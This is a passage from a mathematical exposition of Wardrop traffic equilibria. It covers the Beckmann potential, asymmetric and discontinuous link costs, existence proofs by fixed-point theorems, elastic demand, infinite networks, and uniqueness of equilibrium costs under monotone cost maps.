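| 1 | 2.0625 | 3.625 | 2.25 | 2.5 |
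| 3/2 | 2.25 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 3 |

The lower bound confirms that the minimum is 2. With trial costs of 1 on e1 and e4, the cheapest path costs 2, and the bound is 3/2 · 2 − 1/2 − 1/2 = 2. With trial costs of 3/4, which are the costs when the zigzag path carries no flow, the bound is only 1.6875.

### What the function measures

B has the same units as total travel cost, but the two reach their minima at different flows. As z rises from 0 to 1/2, B falls by 0.0625 while total travel cost rises by 0.375. Total travel cost is lowest, at 2.625, when nobody uses the zigzag.

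One way to picture B is to let traffic enter the network little by little. Each arrival pays the cost of a link at that moment and nothing more when others follow. B is the sum of these payments. Total travel cost instead makes everyone pay the final cost, the one that prevails once all the traffic is there. With costs that never fall, B is therefore at most the total cost, and the two are equal if costs are constant. For the Bureau of Public Roads formula, the link term given in *Topology-Aware Congestion Pricing* (2026) works out at

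bₐxₐ · (1 + 0.03 · (xₐ/Qₐ)⁴)

with the usual settings, whereas total cost has 0.15 in place of 0.03. At capacity the difference is small, 1.03 against 1.15 per vehicle in units of the empty-road cost. At twice capacity it is 1.48 against 3.4.

No driver makes the payments in this picture, and B has no accepted meaning as a measure of welfare. B is useful because moving a little traffic from one path to another changes it at a rate equal to the difference in cost between the two paths, so it falls whenever a small enough number of drivers move to a lower-cost path. The change in B does not include the effect of the move on other drivers. For example, opening the crossing in the Wheatstone network adds a path and removes none, so the minimum of B cannot rise. It falls from 2.0625 to 2, while every journey lengthens from 1.75 to 2.

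Total travel cost is itself the Beckmann function of a different set of link costs. As Wang and colleagues set out, if xₐcₐ(xₐ) is convex and smooth, the flow that minimises total cost is an equilibrium for the link costs

cₐ(xₐ) + xₐ · c′ₐ(xₐ).

The second term is the delay that one more vehicle causes to the traffic already on the link. In the Wheatstone network, it doubles the costs of e1 and e4. If the zigzag is empty, p1 and p2 then cost 2.5 each and the zigzag would cost 3, so nobody would use it.

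Physicists had long known that many equilibria minimise some quantity. Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten noted the parallel with mechanics, adding that it had prompted "some speculation about nature's grand design". In traffic, the equilibrium minimises a single function only when the cost functions have a particular property.

### Costs that interact

Suppose now that the cost of a link may depend on the traffic on other links. A function B whose derivative with respect to each link flow is that link's cost exists if, for all links a and b and at all flows,

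∂cₐ/∂x_b = ∂c_b/∂xₐ.

The condition requires an extra vehicle on link b to add as much to the cost of link a as an extra vehicle on a adds to the cost of b. It is necessary because the two sides are the same second derivative of B, taken in different orders. It is also sufficient, because B can then be built by filling the network from zero and adding up the link cost of each unit of flow as it enters, and the total is the same whatever order the links fill in. Dafermos extended the minimisation approach to such costs in the early 1970s. The simplest case is c(x) = Γx + θ, where Γ is a symmetric matrix and θ a fixed vector, and then B(x) = ½ x · Γx + θ · x. Separable costs satisfy the condition because both derivatives are zero.

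The symmetry condition fails at a junction where a side street gives way to a main road, because vehicles on the main road delay those on the side street but are hardly delayed by them. Suppose the travel cost is 1 + m on the main road and 1 + s + 2m on the side street, where m and s are the flows on the two roads. Integrating the costs as m rises from 0 to 1 and then s rises from 0 to 1 gives 3/2 + 7/2 = 5. Raising s first gives 3/2 + 3/2 = 3. The total depends on the order, so no single function has these costs as its partial derivatives.

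One might try to keep Beckmann's formula anyway, integrating each link's cost over its own flow. Suppose that one unit of traffic wants to use the main road and one unit the side street, and that each has a bypass, at constant costs of 3/2 and 5/2 respectively. At equilibrium m = 1/2 and s = 1/2, since the main road then costs 3/2 and the side street 5/2. The formula gives

m + m²/2 + s + s²/2 + 2ms + (3/2)(1 − m) + (5/2)(1 − s),

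and its minimum is at m = 0, s = 1. The main road is then empty at a cost of 1 while all its drivers take a bypass that costs 3/2. The error comes from the term 2ms, whose derivative with respect to m is 2s. It makes the main road look more expensive by the delay that its drivers impose on the side street, which is no part of their own journey.

The variational inequality uses only the costs at the flow being tested, so it requires no integration. It holds at m = s = 1/2, where each driver's two options cost the same.

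The two directions of a street can affect each other by the same rule and still fail the symmetry condition. If the costs are 1 + x₁ + x₂² and 1 + x₂ + x₁², their derivatives with respect to the opposing flow are 2x₂ and 2x₁, which agree only when the two flows are equal. The condition holds only if the effect of opposing traffic is linear or has some other special form.

Without symmetry, there is in general no function whose gradient gives the link costs, but the equilibrium can sometimes still be recast as the solution of an optimisation problem. Correa and Stier-Moses allow such exceptions, some of them with functions that are not differentiable at certain points, whereas Boyce and colleagues write that the recasting is no longer possible. A simple exception is one OD pair with two parallel roads. The feasible flows then form an interval, and the difference between the two road costs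 is a function of a single variable, so it can always be integrated, however asymmetric the interaction.

### Equilibria that are not minima

Symmetry guarantees that B exists but not that it is convex. Convexity also requires the cost map to be monotone, meaning that (c(x) − c(y)) · (x − y) ≥ 0 for all x and y. For separable costs, this means that no link's cost falls as its own traffic increases. If monotonicity fails, every minimum of B is still an equilibrium, by the first half of the proof, but some equilibria may not be minima.

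Take two parallel roads, a demand of 1, and costs

c₁ = 1 + x₁ + 3x₂, c₂ = 1 + x₂ + 3x₁.

The cross-derivatives are both 3, so the symmetry condition holds and

B = x₁ + x₂ + x₁²/2 + x₂²/2 + 3x₁x₂.

Since x₁ + x₂ = 1, this simplifies to 3/2 + 2x₁x₂. There are three equilibria:

| Flow (x₁, x₂) | Cost of road 1 | Cost of road 2 | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | 4 | 3/2 |
| (0, 1) | 4 | 2 | 3/2 |
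| (1/2, 1/2) | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The first two equilibria are minima of B, and the third is its maximum. The third satisfies the variational inequality because both roads cost 3 there. B has zero slope at that point in both directions and falls only once the flow moves away from it. If a fraction ε of the traffic shifts from road 2 to road 1, the cost of road 1 drops to 3 − 2ε and the cost of road 2 rises to 3 + 2ε, which gives other drivers a reason to follow. A method that looks for minima of B will miss this equilibrium.

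The cars and the minibus from the previous section have separable costs. If x travellers ride the minibus, at a cost of 2 − 2x each, and the rest drive at a cost of 1 each, then B = 1 + x − x². B has minima at x = 0 and x = 1 and a maximum at x = 1/2, and all three points are equilibria. B equals 1 at both minima, but each traveller's cost is 1 when everyone drives and 0 when everyone rides, so comparing the values of B does not show which equilibrium is better for travellers.

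Hard capacity limits also break the equivalence, even if B is convex. *Side-Constrained Dynamic Traffic Equilibria* (2022) reviews the case of separable costs, in which every minimum of B over the flows that respect the limits is an equilibrium, but some equilibria are not minima. This happens because a full link can block a move that several groups of drivers could make together. In the Wheatstone network, suppose that e1 and e4 have zero cost but can carry only half a unit each, that e2 and e3 still have a cost of 1 and the crossing a cost of zero, and that a direct road from O to D has a cost of 10. Of a demand of 1, let half take the zigzag and half the direct road. The zigzag traffic fills both e1 and e4, so drivers on the direct road cannot switch to any other path, and the total cost is 5. If half the traffic took p1 and half p2 instead, every driver would have a cost of 1, for a total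 of 1. With constant costs B is the total cost, so the first flow is an equilibrium far from the minimum.

A charge on each full link, or a queue that causes an equal delay, can make the minimum an ordinary Wardrop equilibrium in which drivers ignore the limits. With a charge of μ on each of e1 and e4, paths p1 and p2 cost 1 + μ, the zigzag 2μ and the direct road 10, so any charge between 1 and 9 works. No charges can do this for the blocked flow, because the charges on e1 and e4 would have to add up to 10 to make the zigzag and the direct road cost the same, yet each would have to be at least 9 to keep drivers off p1 and p2.

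## Does an equilibrium always exist?

The junction of a main road and a side street has an equilibrium even though no single function has its two costs as partial derivatives. More generally, with fixed demands and finitely many paths, every network with continuous costs has an equilibrium, even if the cost of one link depends on traffic on others. *Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents* (2026) states the general theorem, which goes back to Hartman and Stampacchia's 1966 paper. If K is a nonempty, compact, convex set and G is a continuous map on K, the variational inequality for G on K has a solution. The theorem does not require costs to rise with traffic. As Nagurney points out, X is compact when demands are fixed, so continuity is the only condition left to check.

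### A map whose fixed points are equilibria

The proof turns the inequality into a question about a map from X to itself. Write P(z) for the point of X nearest to z, called the projection of z onto X. The map is

T(x) = P(x − c(x)).

Subtracting c(x) takes the most flow off the links with the highest cost, and the projection then restores a feasible flow. The equilibria are the flows that T leaves unchanged.

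P(z) is well defined. X has a point nearest to z because it is compact. This point is unique because the midpoint of two distinct nearest points would also lie in X and would be closer to z.

There is a simple test for the nearest point: u = P(z) exactly when

(z − u) · (y − u) ≤ 0 for every y in X.

To see why, move from u a fraction t of the way towards y. The squared distance to z changes by −2t (z − u) · (y − u) + t²|y − u|². If the inner product were positive for some y in X, a small step would reduce the distance, so u would not be the nearest point. If it is at most zero for every y in X, the change at t = 1 is at least zero, so no point of X is nearer to z than u.

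The test also shows that P is continuous. Let u = P(z) and v = P(w). Applying the test to u with y = v, and to v with y = u, and adding the two inequalities gives

|v − u|² ≤ (w − z) · (v − u) ≤ |w − z| · |v − u|,

so |v − u| ≤ |w − z|. Projecting two points never moves them further apart. Since c is continuous too, so is T.

By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous map from a nonempty compact convex set into itself has at least one fixed point. In one dimension, this means that a continuous curve from the left side of a square to the right side must meet the diagonal. T therefore has a fixed point x∗, which satisfies x∗ = P(x∗ − c(x∗)). Putting z = x∗ − c(x∗) and u = x∗ into the test gives −c(x∗) · (y − x∗) ≤ 0 for every y in X, which is the variational inequality. Reversing these steps shows that every equilibrium is a fixed point of T.

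Suppose two parallel links have costs 1 and x₂, and the demand is 1. At (1/2, 1/2) the costs are 1 and 1/2, so x − c(x) = (−1/2, 0). T returns the nearest pair of flows adding up to 1, which is (1/4, 3/4). At (0, 1) both links cost 1, so x − c(x) = (−1, 0), and T returns (0, 1), which is the equilibrium. Each application of T halves the flow on the first link, so repeating it leads to the equilibrium from any starting point.

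Iterating T does not always lead to an equilibrium. If the second link has cost function 4x₂ instead, T sends (1, 0) to (1/2, 1/2) and back again, so the iteration never reaches the equilibrium at (3/4, 1/4). Brouwer's theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists but gives no method for finding it.

The same proof works for path flows, with F in place of X and C in place of c. It then covers path costs that are not sums of link costs, and drivers who know only some of the paths. Aashtiani and Magnanti knew of no earlier existence proof that allowed both. Two proofs from 1979, one by Smith and one by Dietrich Braess and G. Koch, assumed fixed demands and path costs that are sums of link costs. Braess and Koch also assumed monotone costs.

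### A second proof, from the cheapest paths

A proof using Kakutani's fixed-point theorem can stay closer to what drivers do. Li, Skopalik and Uetz (2026) give one in *Selfish routing games with priority lanes*, for a model where drivers can pay for priority on each link, and describe it as a simplification of Smith's proof.

For a feasible path flow f, let B(f) be the set of feasible flows that use only paths whose cost is minimal when the flow is f. Then f is an equilibrium exactly when f belongs to B(f).

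B attaches a whole set of flows to each f. For such maps on a nonempty compact convex set, Kakutani's theorem guarantees a point that belongs to its own set if three conditions hold:

- B(f) is never empty. With finitely many paths, each OD pair has a cheapest one.
- B(f) is convex. A mixture of two flows that use only cheapest paths also uses only those paths.
- B has a closed graph, which means that if fⁿ tends to f, gⁿ tends to g, and each gⁿ is in B(fⁿ), then g is in B(f). Any path that carries traffic in g also carries traffic in gⁿ once n is large, so it is a cheapest path at fⁿ. Because costs are continuous, it is still a cheapest path at f.

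In the Wheatstone network with demand 3/2, B(3/4, 3/4, 0) contains only the flow (0, 0, 3/2), which puts everyone on the zigzag. B(0, 0, 3/2) consists of all divisions of the traffic between p1 and p2. These jumps made the repeated linear programmes cycle. At the equilibrium (1/2, 1/2, 1/2) all three paths cost 2, so B is the whole triangle of feasible flows, which includes the equilibrium itself. A rule that picked one flow from each B(f) could easily miss the equilibrium, so the proof has to keep all the tied flows.

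### Removing compactness or convexity

Each assumption about the feasible set excludes a simple counterexample. Suppose demand is 1, two roads have constant travel costs 1 and 2, and a regulation requires the first road to carry strictly less than 1/2. The feasible set is then not closed, and no feasible flow satisfies the variational inequality, because a few more drivers could always move to the first road. If the regulation allowed exactly 1/2, the solution would be (1/2, 1/2).

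If traffic cannot divide, the set of feasible flows is not convex and an equilibrium may not exist. Suppose two identical roads each have a cost equal to their traffic, and one unit of traffic has to travel as a single convoy. Whichever road it takes costs 1 and the other costs 0, so neither of the two feasible flows satisfies the variational inequality. The even split (1/2, 1/2) would satisfy it but is not feasible.

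Convexity can fail in a less obvious way when flows vary over time and the number of vehicles on a link at once is limited. For such dynamic models, Zhong, Sumalee, Friesz and Lam defined equilibrium by a variational inequality and claimed in 2011 that a solution always exists, because the set of flows that respect the limits is convex. In *Side-Constrained Dynamic Traffic Equilibria*, Lukas Graf and Tobias Harks show by counterexample that the set need not be convex and that the inequality may have no solution. They instead define equilibrium through the switches available to small groups of travellers. For some versions of this definition, they prove existence by replacing the limits with increasingly steep penalties, but this method fails for stricter versions.

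### Demand that responds to cost

So far the demand dₖ of each OD pair has been fixed. But some people stay at home or take the train when the roads are slow, so the model with elastic demand makes dₖ a function Dₖ(λ) of the OD costs. Aashtiani and Magnanti let it depend on the OD costs of all pairs, because the number of shopping trips to one centre depends on the journey time to a competing centre. An equilibrium consists of path flows f and OD costs λ such that the used paths of each pair k have minimal cost λₖ and the total flow of the pair equals Dₖ(λ).

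The feasible set no longer limits traffic, so Brouwer's theorem does not apply directly. Aashtiani and Magnanti start from their complementarity problem for z = (f, λ) and a map H, whose entries are Cₚ(f) − λₖ for each path p of OD pair k and, for each OD pair k, its traffic minus its demand Dₖ(λ). They consider the map that subtracts H(z) from z and replaces any negative entry of the result with zero. At a fixed point, every entry of H(z) is at least zero, and it equals zero wherever the matching entry of z is positive. The fixed points are therefore the solutions of the complementarity problem.

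The set of vectors z ≥ 0 is unbounded, so the proof caps the map. Path flows are capped at K₁, which is larger than any possible demand, and OD costs are capped at K₂, which is larger than any path cost possible when path flows are at most K₁. These numbers exist if demand is bounded and path costs are continuous. The capped map is the projection map T for the resulting box, so it sends the box into itself and has a fixed point by Brouwer's theorem. It remains to show, assuming that all path costs are positive, that neither cap is in force at the fixed point.

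- Suppose λₖ = K₂. Every path of pair k then costs less than λₖ, so the map raises the flow on each of them, and a flow can stay fixed only if it is already at its cap K₁. But then the pair has more traffic than demand, so the map lowers λₖ, which contradicts the assumption that λₖ is fixed.
- Suppose fₚ = K₁. The pair again has more traffic than demand, so λₖ can stay fixed only at zero. Path p costs more than zero, so the map lowers fₚ, which is again a contradiction.

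The fixed point therefore solves the uncapped problem, and with positive costs it is an equilibrium.

If costs can be zero, the flows at the fixed point may add up to more than the demand, but an equilibrium still exists. To show this, we add a small ε > 0 to every path cost, take an equilibrium of the new problem, and let ε shrink to zero. The flows and OD costs stay bounded, so some sequence of these equilibria converges, and its limit satisfies the equilibrium conditions for the original costs.

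The bound on demand matters more. If a road costs nothing to use at any level of traffic, and demand is 1/λ at travel cost λ, no equilibrium exists with a finite number of travellers. Several demand formulas in use grow without limit as travel time falls to zero. Aashtiani and Magnanti handle these by assuming that every path cost exceeds some fixed ε, and that demand is bounded for OD costs of at least ε. Subtracting ε from all costs then gives a problem that the theorem covers.

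Nagurney reaches existence through a variational inequality in flows and demands together. Here the given function is λₖ(d), the cost that the last traveller of pair k is willing to pay when the demands are d. The equilibrium (x∗, d∗) satisfies

c(x∗) · (x − x∗) − λ(d∗) · (d − d∗) ≥ 0

for every demand vector d and every link flow x that meets it. She assumes that c and λ are continuous and that there are two positive numbers k₁ and k₂ such that no link ever costs less than k₁, and λₖ(d) is below k₁ whenever pair k has a demand of k₂ or more. In other words, once k₂ people are travelling, the last of them would not pay even for the cheapest link in the network.

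Restricting every demand to at most k₂ makes the feasible set compact, so the restricted problem has a solution, with demands d∗. If some pair k had demand exactly k₂, taking a little traffic off one of its used paths would still give a feasible flow, so the inequality would require that path to cost at most λₖ(d∗). But the path costs at least k₁, and λₖ(d∗) is below k₁. All demands are therefore below k₂, so a small enough step from the solution towards any feasible flow of the original problem stays within the restriction. The inequality holds for this small step, and since both of its terms are proportional to the length of the step, it also holds for the full step.

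Knight's two roads take 20 minutes and 10 + x minutes. If the last of d hundred drivers per hour in total would tolerate a trip of at most 35 − d minutes, then k₁ = 10 and k₂ = 26 work, since 35 − 26 = 9 is less than 10. At equilibrium d = 15 and every trip takes 20 minutes, the longest the last driver will tolerate.

### Costs that jump

Some real costs are not continuous. For example, a toll may rise by a fixed amount when traffic passes a threshold. *Optimization formulations and static equilibrium in congested transportation networks* (de Palma and Nesterov, 1998) gives traffic lights and signalised intersections as other examples.

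Two parallel links with a total demand of 1 can have no equilibrium. Suppose link 2 always costs 2, while link 1 costs 1 when its load is below 1/2 and 3 otherwise. If link 1 carries less than 1/2, the drivers on link 2 would rather be on link 1. If it carries 1/2 or more, its drivers have a cost of 3 and would rather be on link 2. The map T sends a load s on link 1 to s + 1/2 if s is below 1/2, and to s − 1/2 otherwise, so its graph jumps from above the diagonal to below it at s = 1/2, and T has no fixed point.

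Now change the cost of link 1 at a single point, so that it still costs 1 at a load of exactly 1/2. At the flow (1/2, 1/2), link 1 costs 1 and link 2 costs 2, so this is still not a Wardrop equilibrium. But the flow is stable against switching, because however few drivers move from link 2 to link 1, the load on link 1 exceeds 1/2 and its cost rises to 3.

Bernstein and Smith (1994), in *Equilibria for Networks with Lower Semicontinuous Costs*, built a definition on this kind of stability. (This is Tony Smith, not the Michael Smith of 1979.) A flow f is a *user equilibrium* if, for every used path p and every path q of the same OD pair,

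Cₚ(f) ≤ lim inf C_q(f + ε1_q − ε1ₚ) as ε falls to zero.

The flow in brackets is f after an amount ε has moved from p to q. The lower limit, lim inf, is the smallest value that the cost of q approaches as ε shrinks to zero. If costs are continuous, this limit equals C_q(f) and the definition reduces to Wardrop's.

Earlier authors had taken group switching more literally. According to *Side-Constrained Dynamic Traffic Equilibria*, Michael Smith proposed in 1984 that no group of any size should gain by a feasible switch, and found that such equilibria may not exist even if costs are continuous and monotone. Dafermos required only that no sufficiently small group should gain, as Christodoulou, Mehlhorn and Pyrga (2012) explain in *Improving the Price of Anarchy for Selfish Routing via Coordination Mechanisms*, but such an equilibrium may not exist either. Let two roads have costs 4x₁ and x₂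 + 2x₁ and a demand of 1. The cost map is strictly monotone, and both roads cost 4/3 at the Wardrop equilibrium (1/3, 2/3). If a group of size ε moves from road 1 to road 2, its presence on road 2 raises the cost there by ε, but its absence from road 1 lowers that cost by 2ε. The group's cost falls to 4/3 − ε, so it gains however small it is, although a single negligible driver would gain nothing by switching.

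| Definition | A used path must cost no more than the alternative ... | Costs 4x₁ and x₂ + 2x₁ | Step cost, still 1 at load 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wardrop | at present | (1/3, 2/3) | none |
| Michael Smith, 1984 | after a group of any size has switched | none | (1/2, 1/2) |
| Dafermos | after any sufficiently small group has switched | none | (1/2, 1/2) |
| Bernstein and Smith | in the limit as the group shrinks to nothing | (1/3, 2/3) | (1/2, 1/2) |

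Only the last definition gives an equilibrium in both cases. Even that definition gives none if link 1 already has cost 3 at a load of 1/2, because drivers on link 1 then want to leave at that load, and drivers on link 2 want to join at any lower load.

The two versions of link 1 differ in *lower semicontinuity*. A cost function is lower semicontinuous if its value at a point never exceeds the values it approaches nearby. For a cost that never falls with traffic, this means the lower value applies at a jump. Bernstein and Smith prove that user equilibria exist under fairly general conditions if costs have this property, and use the result to design step tolls that guarantee an equilibrium. Christodoulou and colleagues note that the theorem also requires costs to be "regular", a further technical condition, and warn that without such conditions an equilibrium may not exist even on two parallel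 links with nondecreasing costs.

For separable costs that never fall with traffic, the Beckmann function gives a short proof of existence. Because it is an integral, it does not depend on the cost at any single point. In both versions of the example it equals 2 − x₁ up to x₁ = 1/2 and 1 + x₁ beyond, so its minimum is at 1/2. In a general network, let f minimize the function, and move a small amount ε of traffic from path p to path q. Per unit moved, the function rises by about the total cost of the links that only q uses, taken just above their current loads, and falls by about the total cost of the links that only p uses, taken just below theirs. The rise is at least as large as the fall because f is a minimum. By lower semicontinuity, the cost just below the current load equals the current cost, so the current cost of p is no more than the cost of q after the move.

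Without lower semicontinuity, the last step fails. *Selfish Routing in Capacitated Networks* (Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses, 2004) repeats an example by Florian and Hearn with two links and a demand of 2. The first link costs xₐ. The second costs x_b when its load is below 1 and x_b + 1 otherwise. The Beckmann function has its minimum at (1, 1), where the links cost 1 and 2, so drivers on the second link want to switch to the first.

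The survey by Correa and Stier-Moses cites de Palma and Nesterov for the claim that Wardrop equilibria still exist when costs are only lower semicontinuous. Taken literally, this claim is false, as the step-cost example shows. Because neither Wardrop nor user equilibria can be used in some of their cases, de Palma and Nesterov propose a new concept, the *normal equilibrium*, which exists under very general assumptions.

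The variational inequality also remains usable in a modified form if a cost may take any value within its jump. In the example, we can set the cost of link 1 at a load of 1/2 to 2, halfway between 1 and 3. Both links then cost 2, and (1/2, 1/2) satisfies the inequality. Correa and colleagues use such intermediate values to bound the total travel cost of these equilibria.

The intermediate value has a physical meaning if the jump stands for a very steep rise. Correa and colleagues consider two parallel links with a demand of 2. The first has a cost of 1 and a capacity of 1, and the second has a cost of 2 and no capacity limit. They replace the capacity with a continuous cost of 1 + η/(1 − x), which tends to infinity as the load x approaches 1. The Wardrop equilibrium is then (1 − η, 1 + η), and both links cost 2. As η shrinks, the flow tends to (1, 1) but the total travel cost stays at 4,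 whereas the same flow costs only 3 with the hard capacity. A user equilibrium can therefore predict the flow well but the costs badly, because drivers on the first link may spend the difference waiting in a queue.

Hard capacities are the extreme case, in which the cost jumps to infinity once a link is full. If at least one flow respects all the capacities, and costs are separable, continuous and nondecreasing, the same minimisation shows that a user equilibrium exists. Other definitions of equilibrium under capacities are looser. Torbjörn Larsson and Michael Patriksson's definition requires only that no used path costs more than a path with spare capacity on every link. If a full link leads to two parallel roads that cost 1 and 5, both paths count as full, so everyone taking the road that costs 5 can be an equilibrium. Bernstein and Smith's definition rules this out, because a driver who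 switches roads after the full link adds no flow to that link.

An example in *Congestion Games with Heterogeneous Valuations* (2026) shows that the choice of definition also affects whether an equilibrium exists in routing with link capacities. For timetabled public transport, *An Equilibrium Model for Schedule-Based Transit Networks with Hard Vehicle Capacities* (2024) replaces the capacity of each vehicle with a boarding cost that is zero until the vehicle is full and then exceeds the cost of any available journey. The equilibria of the model with capacities are exactly the user equilibria for these costs. *Computing all Wardrop Equilibria parametrized by the Flow Demand* (2018) adopts the definition because it makes one-way links a special case of two-way links with discontinuous costs.

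### Infinitely many routes

Both fixed-point proofs need finitely many paths. Calvert (2000), in *Wardrop Equilibria in an Infinite Network*, shows with two examples what can happen otherwise.

The first is an infinite ladder lying on its side. Traffic enters at the left end of the top rail and must reach the left end of the bottom rail. It travels right along the top, comes down one of the rungs and returns left along the bottom. Link costs fall so quickly from left to right that going one rung further always lowers the total cost. For example, if links at distance n cost 10⁻ⁿ, the routes cost 1, 0.3, 0.23, 0.223 and so on, approaching 2/9 without reaching it. No route is cheapest, so there is no equilibrium. The set of flows is not compact, because if all the traffic moves to rung n and n grows, the flow on each fixed route tends to zero and the limit carries no traffic. Calvert's remedy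 is to add a route that runs along the whole top rail and back along the whole bottom one.

This remedy is not always enough. Suppose a road has infinitely many stages, with n identical parallel links at stage n, and a demand of 1 travels its whole length. At equilibrium each link at stage n must carry 1/n. A single route uses one link at every stage, so it carries at most 1/n for every n, and therefore carries nothing. This contradicts the requirement that the flows on all the routes add up to 1.

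The difficulty comes from assigning traffic to each route separately, so Calvert assigns it to sets of routes instead, which makes the flow a *measure*. All the routes through a given link at stage 3 together carry 1/3, although each alone carries none, as if travellers picked a link at random at every stage. To prove existence, he defines the distance between two routes as the total weight of the links that only one of them uses, with link weights that have a finite sum. The set of routes, with its limits added, is then compact, path costs vary continuously over it, and the measures that meet the demands form a compact convex set. His theorem covers costs that are straight-line functions of the link flows, with coefficients small enough for infinite routes to have finite costs. Unlike the finite theorem, it also requires monotone costs, because he uses a result about monotone maps. He leaves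 open whether it extends to costs that are not straight-line functions.

Carlier, Jimenez and Santambrogio (2008), in *Optimal transportation with traffic congestion and Wardrop equilibria*, remove the network altogether. Their city is a convex region of the plane in which people may travel along any curve. The distributions of homes and of services are given, but who travels to which service is part of the solution. A travel pattern is a probability measure on curves, and it produces a traffic intensity i(x), roughly the distance travelled per unit of area around the point x. The problem is to minimise

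∫ H(i(x)) dx

over all travel patterns, where H is increasing and convex. This integral plays the part of the Beckmann function, and its derivative H′(i(x)) plays the part of the link cost, as the cost per unit of distance at x.

The proof that a minimum exists starts with a sequence of patterns whose totals approach the lowest possible value. It assumes that H grows like a power q of the intensity, with q greater than 1, and that at least one pattern has a finite total. The growth of H keeps the average length of the journeys bounded, so part of the sequence converges to a limiting pattern. Journeys may become shorter in the limit, as a zigzag with ever smaller teeth becomes a straight line, but they cannot become longer. The intensity of the limiting pattern is therefore nowhere above the limit of the intensities, and since H is increasing and convex, the limiting pattern attains the minimum.

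Showing that the minimum is an equilibrium is harder. The minimisation determines the cost H′(i(x)) only up to sets of zero area, and a curve has zero area, so the cost of a journey is not yet defined. Carlier and colleagues define it as a limit of journey costs for continuous cost functions. They show that if q is less than 2, the minimal cost between two points varies continuously with the points. If H is also strictly convex, almost all travellers at the minimum follow curves of minimal cost. The condition on q means that the cost of crossing a point must grow less than proportionally with the traffic there. This excludes costs that grow linearly with traffic, and also the fourth-power growth in the Bureau of Public Roads formula.

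## Which parts of an equilibrium are unique?

A network can have more than one equilibrium. The example with cars and a minibus has three, with different journey costs, because the cost of the minibus falls with use. If costs are separable and never fall as traffic grows, the equilibria are *essentially unique*, which means that their flows can differ but every link has the same cost in all of them. A planner can then predict how long journeys will take, but may not be able to predict which roads drivers will use.

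### Monotone cost maps

Uniqueness depends on how costs respond when traffic moves from some links to others. Recall that a cost map c is *monotone* if

(c(x) − c(y)) · (x − y) ≥ 0 for all flows x and y.

The product multiplies each link's change in cost by its change in flow and adds up the results, so it is at least zero if, on balance, costs rise where traffic rises. The map is *strictly monotone* if the product is positive whenever x and y differ. It is *strongly monotone* if there is a number μ > 0 such that

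(c(x) − c(y)) · (x − y) ≥ μ · |x − y|² for all x and y.

With separable costs, each term of the product involves a single link, so the map is strictly monotone if every link's cost strictly increases with its flow, and strongly monotone if every cost curve has a slope of at least μ > 0 everywhere. The Bureau of Public Roads formula is strictly but not strongly monotone, because its slope, 0.6 · bₐxₐ³/Qₐ⁴, is zero on an empty road. *On Non-Monotone Variational Inequalities* (2025) generalizes strong monotonicity by allowing any exponent greater than 1 in place of 2. The formula satisfies this condition with exponent 5, since the cost grows with the fourth power of the flow and the product adds one more factor of flow.

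Path costs inherit monotonicity from link costs, but not strict monotonicity. If the path flows f and g produce the link flows x and y, then

(C(f) − C(g)) · (f − g) = (c(x) − c(y)) · (x − y).

Two different path flows can produce the same link flow, and the product is then zero however steeply the link costs rise.

### Why all equilibria have the same link costs

Let costs be separable and never fall with traffic, and let x and y be the link flows of two equilibria. Each satisfies the variational inequality, so we can test x against y and y against x:

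c(x) · (y − x) ≥ 0 and c(y) · (x − y) ≥ 0.

Adding the two gives

Σₐ (cₐ(xₐ) − cₐ(yₐ)) · (xₐ − yₐ) ≤ 0.

But no term of this sum is negative, because the cost of a link never decreases as its traffic increases. Since the sum is at most zero, every term must be zero. So on every link either the two flows are equal or the two costs are equal, and equal flows also give equal costs. Therefore c(x) = c(y).

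We can therefore speak of *the* equilibrium link costs, c∗. They determine the cost of every path, so the OD cost λₖ and the total travel cost, Σ dₖλₖ, are the same in all equilibria. The set of minimal-cost paths is also the same, so a path that costs more than λₖ carries no flow in any equilibrium. Much other work assumes that equilibrium costs are unique. Chen, Wang and Yu (2026), in *A Combinatorial Characterization of Immunity to the Strong Braess Paradox*, ask which systems of routes or resources can never make some group of users worse off when costs or demands fall. This question is well defined only because each group has a single equilibrium cost before the change and a single one after it. Comparisons between the total cost at equilibrium and the lowest possible total cost also rely on this uniqueness.

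Quantities that depend on flows as well as costs need not be the same at every equilibrium. For instance, Anjos and Neto note that a toll-setter's objective, such as revenue, may differ between equilibria if costs do not strictly increase with flow.

The argument needs separability to show that no single term is negative. If costs interact, a negative term on one link can cancel a positive term on another. *Finite Convergence Analysis and Weak Sharp Solutions for Variational Inequalities* (2017) notes in passing that the conclusion still holds for a wider class of cost maps, called pseudomonotone-plus. For such a map, c(y) · (x − y) ≥ 0 implies c(x) · (x − y) ≥ 0, and if the second product is zero, then c(x) = c(y). Suppose x and y are both solutions. Since y is a solution, c(y) · (x − y) ≥ 0, and so c(x) · (x − y) ≥ 0. Since x is a solution, c(x) · (x − y) ≤ 0. This product is therefore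 zero, and c(x) = c(y).

Another proof uses the Beckmann function B. Wang and colleagues give a short version, citing Smith and Michael Patriksson for the result, which they treat as classical. If x and y both minimise B, then so does every mixture of them, because B is convex. B is therefore constant on the segment from x to y. B is also a sum of convex functions, one for each link. Such a sum can be constant only if each function is a straight line on the segment, because no convex function can bend downward to offset an upward bend in another. The slope of a link's function is the link's cost, so the cost does not change between xₐ and yₐ.

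The convexity proof shows directly that the cost is constant between the two flows. In the first proof, this follows because the costs are equal at both ends and never decrease in between. The first proof does not use the function B, so parts of it also apply to costs that have no such function. When the cost map is strictly monotone, the sum above would be positive if x and y differed, so there is only one equilibrium link flow. This holds even if the cost of one link depends on the flow on others.

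### Same costs, different link flows

Suppose two parallel links have costs max(1, x₁) and 1, and the demand is 2. Any flow with x₁ between 0 and 1 is an equilibrium, because both links then cost 1. If x₁ were larger, the first link would cost more than the second, and drivers would want to leave it. Each traveller's cost is 1 and the total cost is 2 in all of these equilibria, but the first link may carry anything from no traffic to half of it, which matters to residents along that road.

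If the cost of a link strictly increases with its traffic, equal costs imply equal flows, so the link carries the same traffic in every equilibrium. If this holds for all links, the link flows are unique. *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025), a textbook, proves this by showing that B is strictly convex. The main version of the proof assumes that every cost curve has a positive slope at every flow, but the Bureau of Public Roads formula has zero slope on an empty road. The book adds that strictly increasing costs are enough, which covers this formula.

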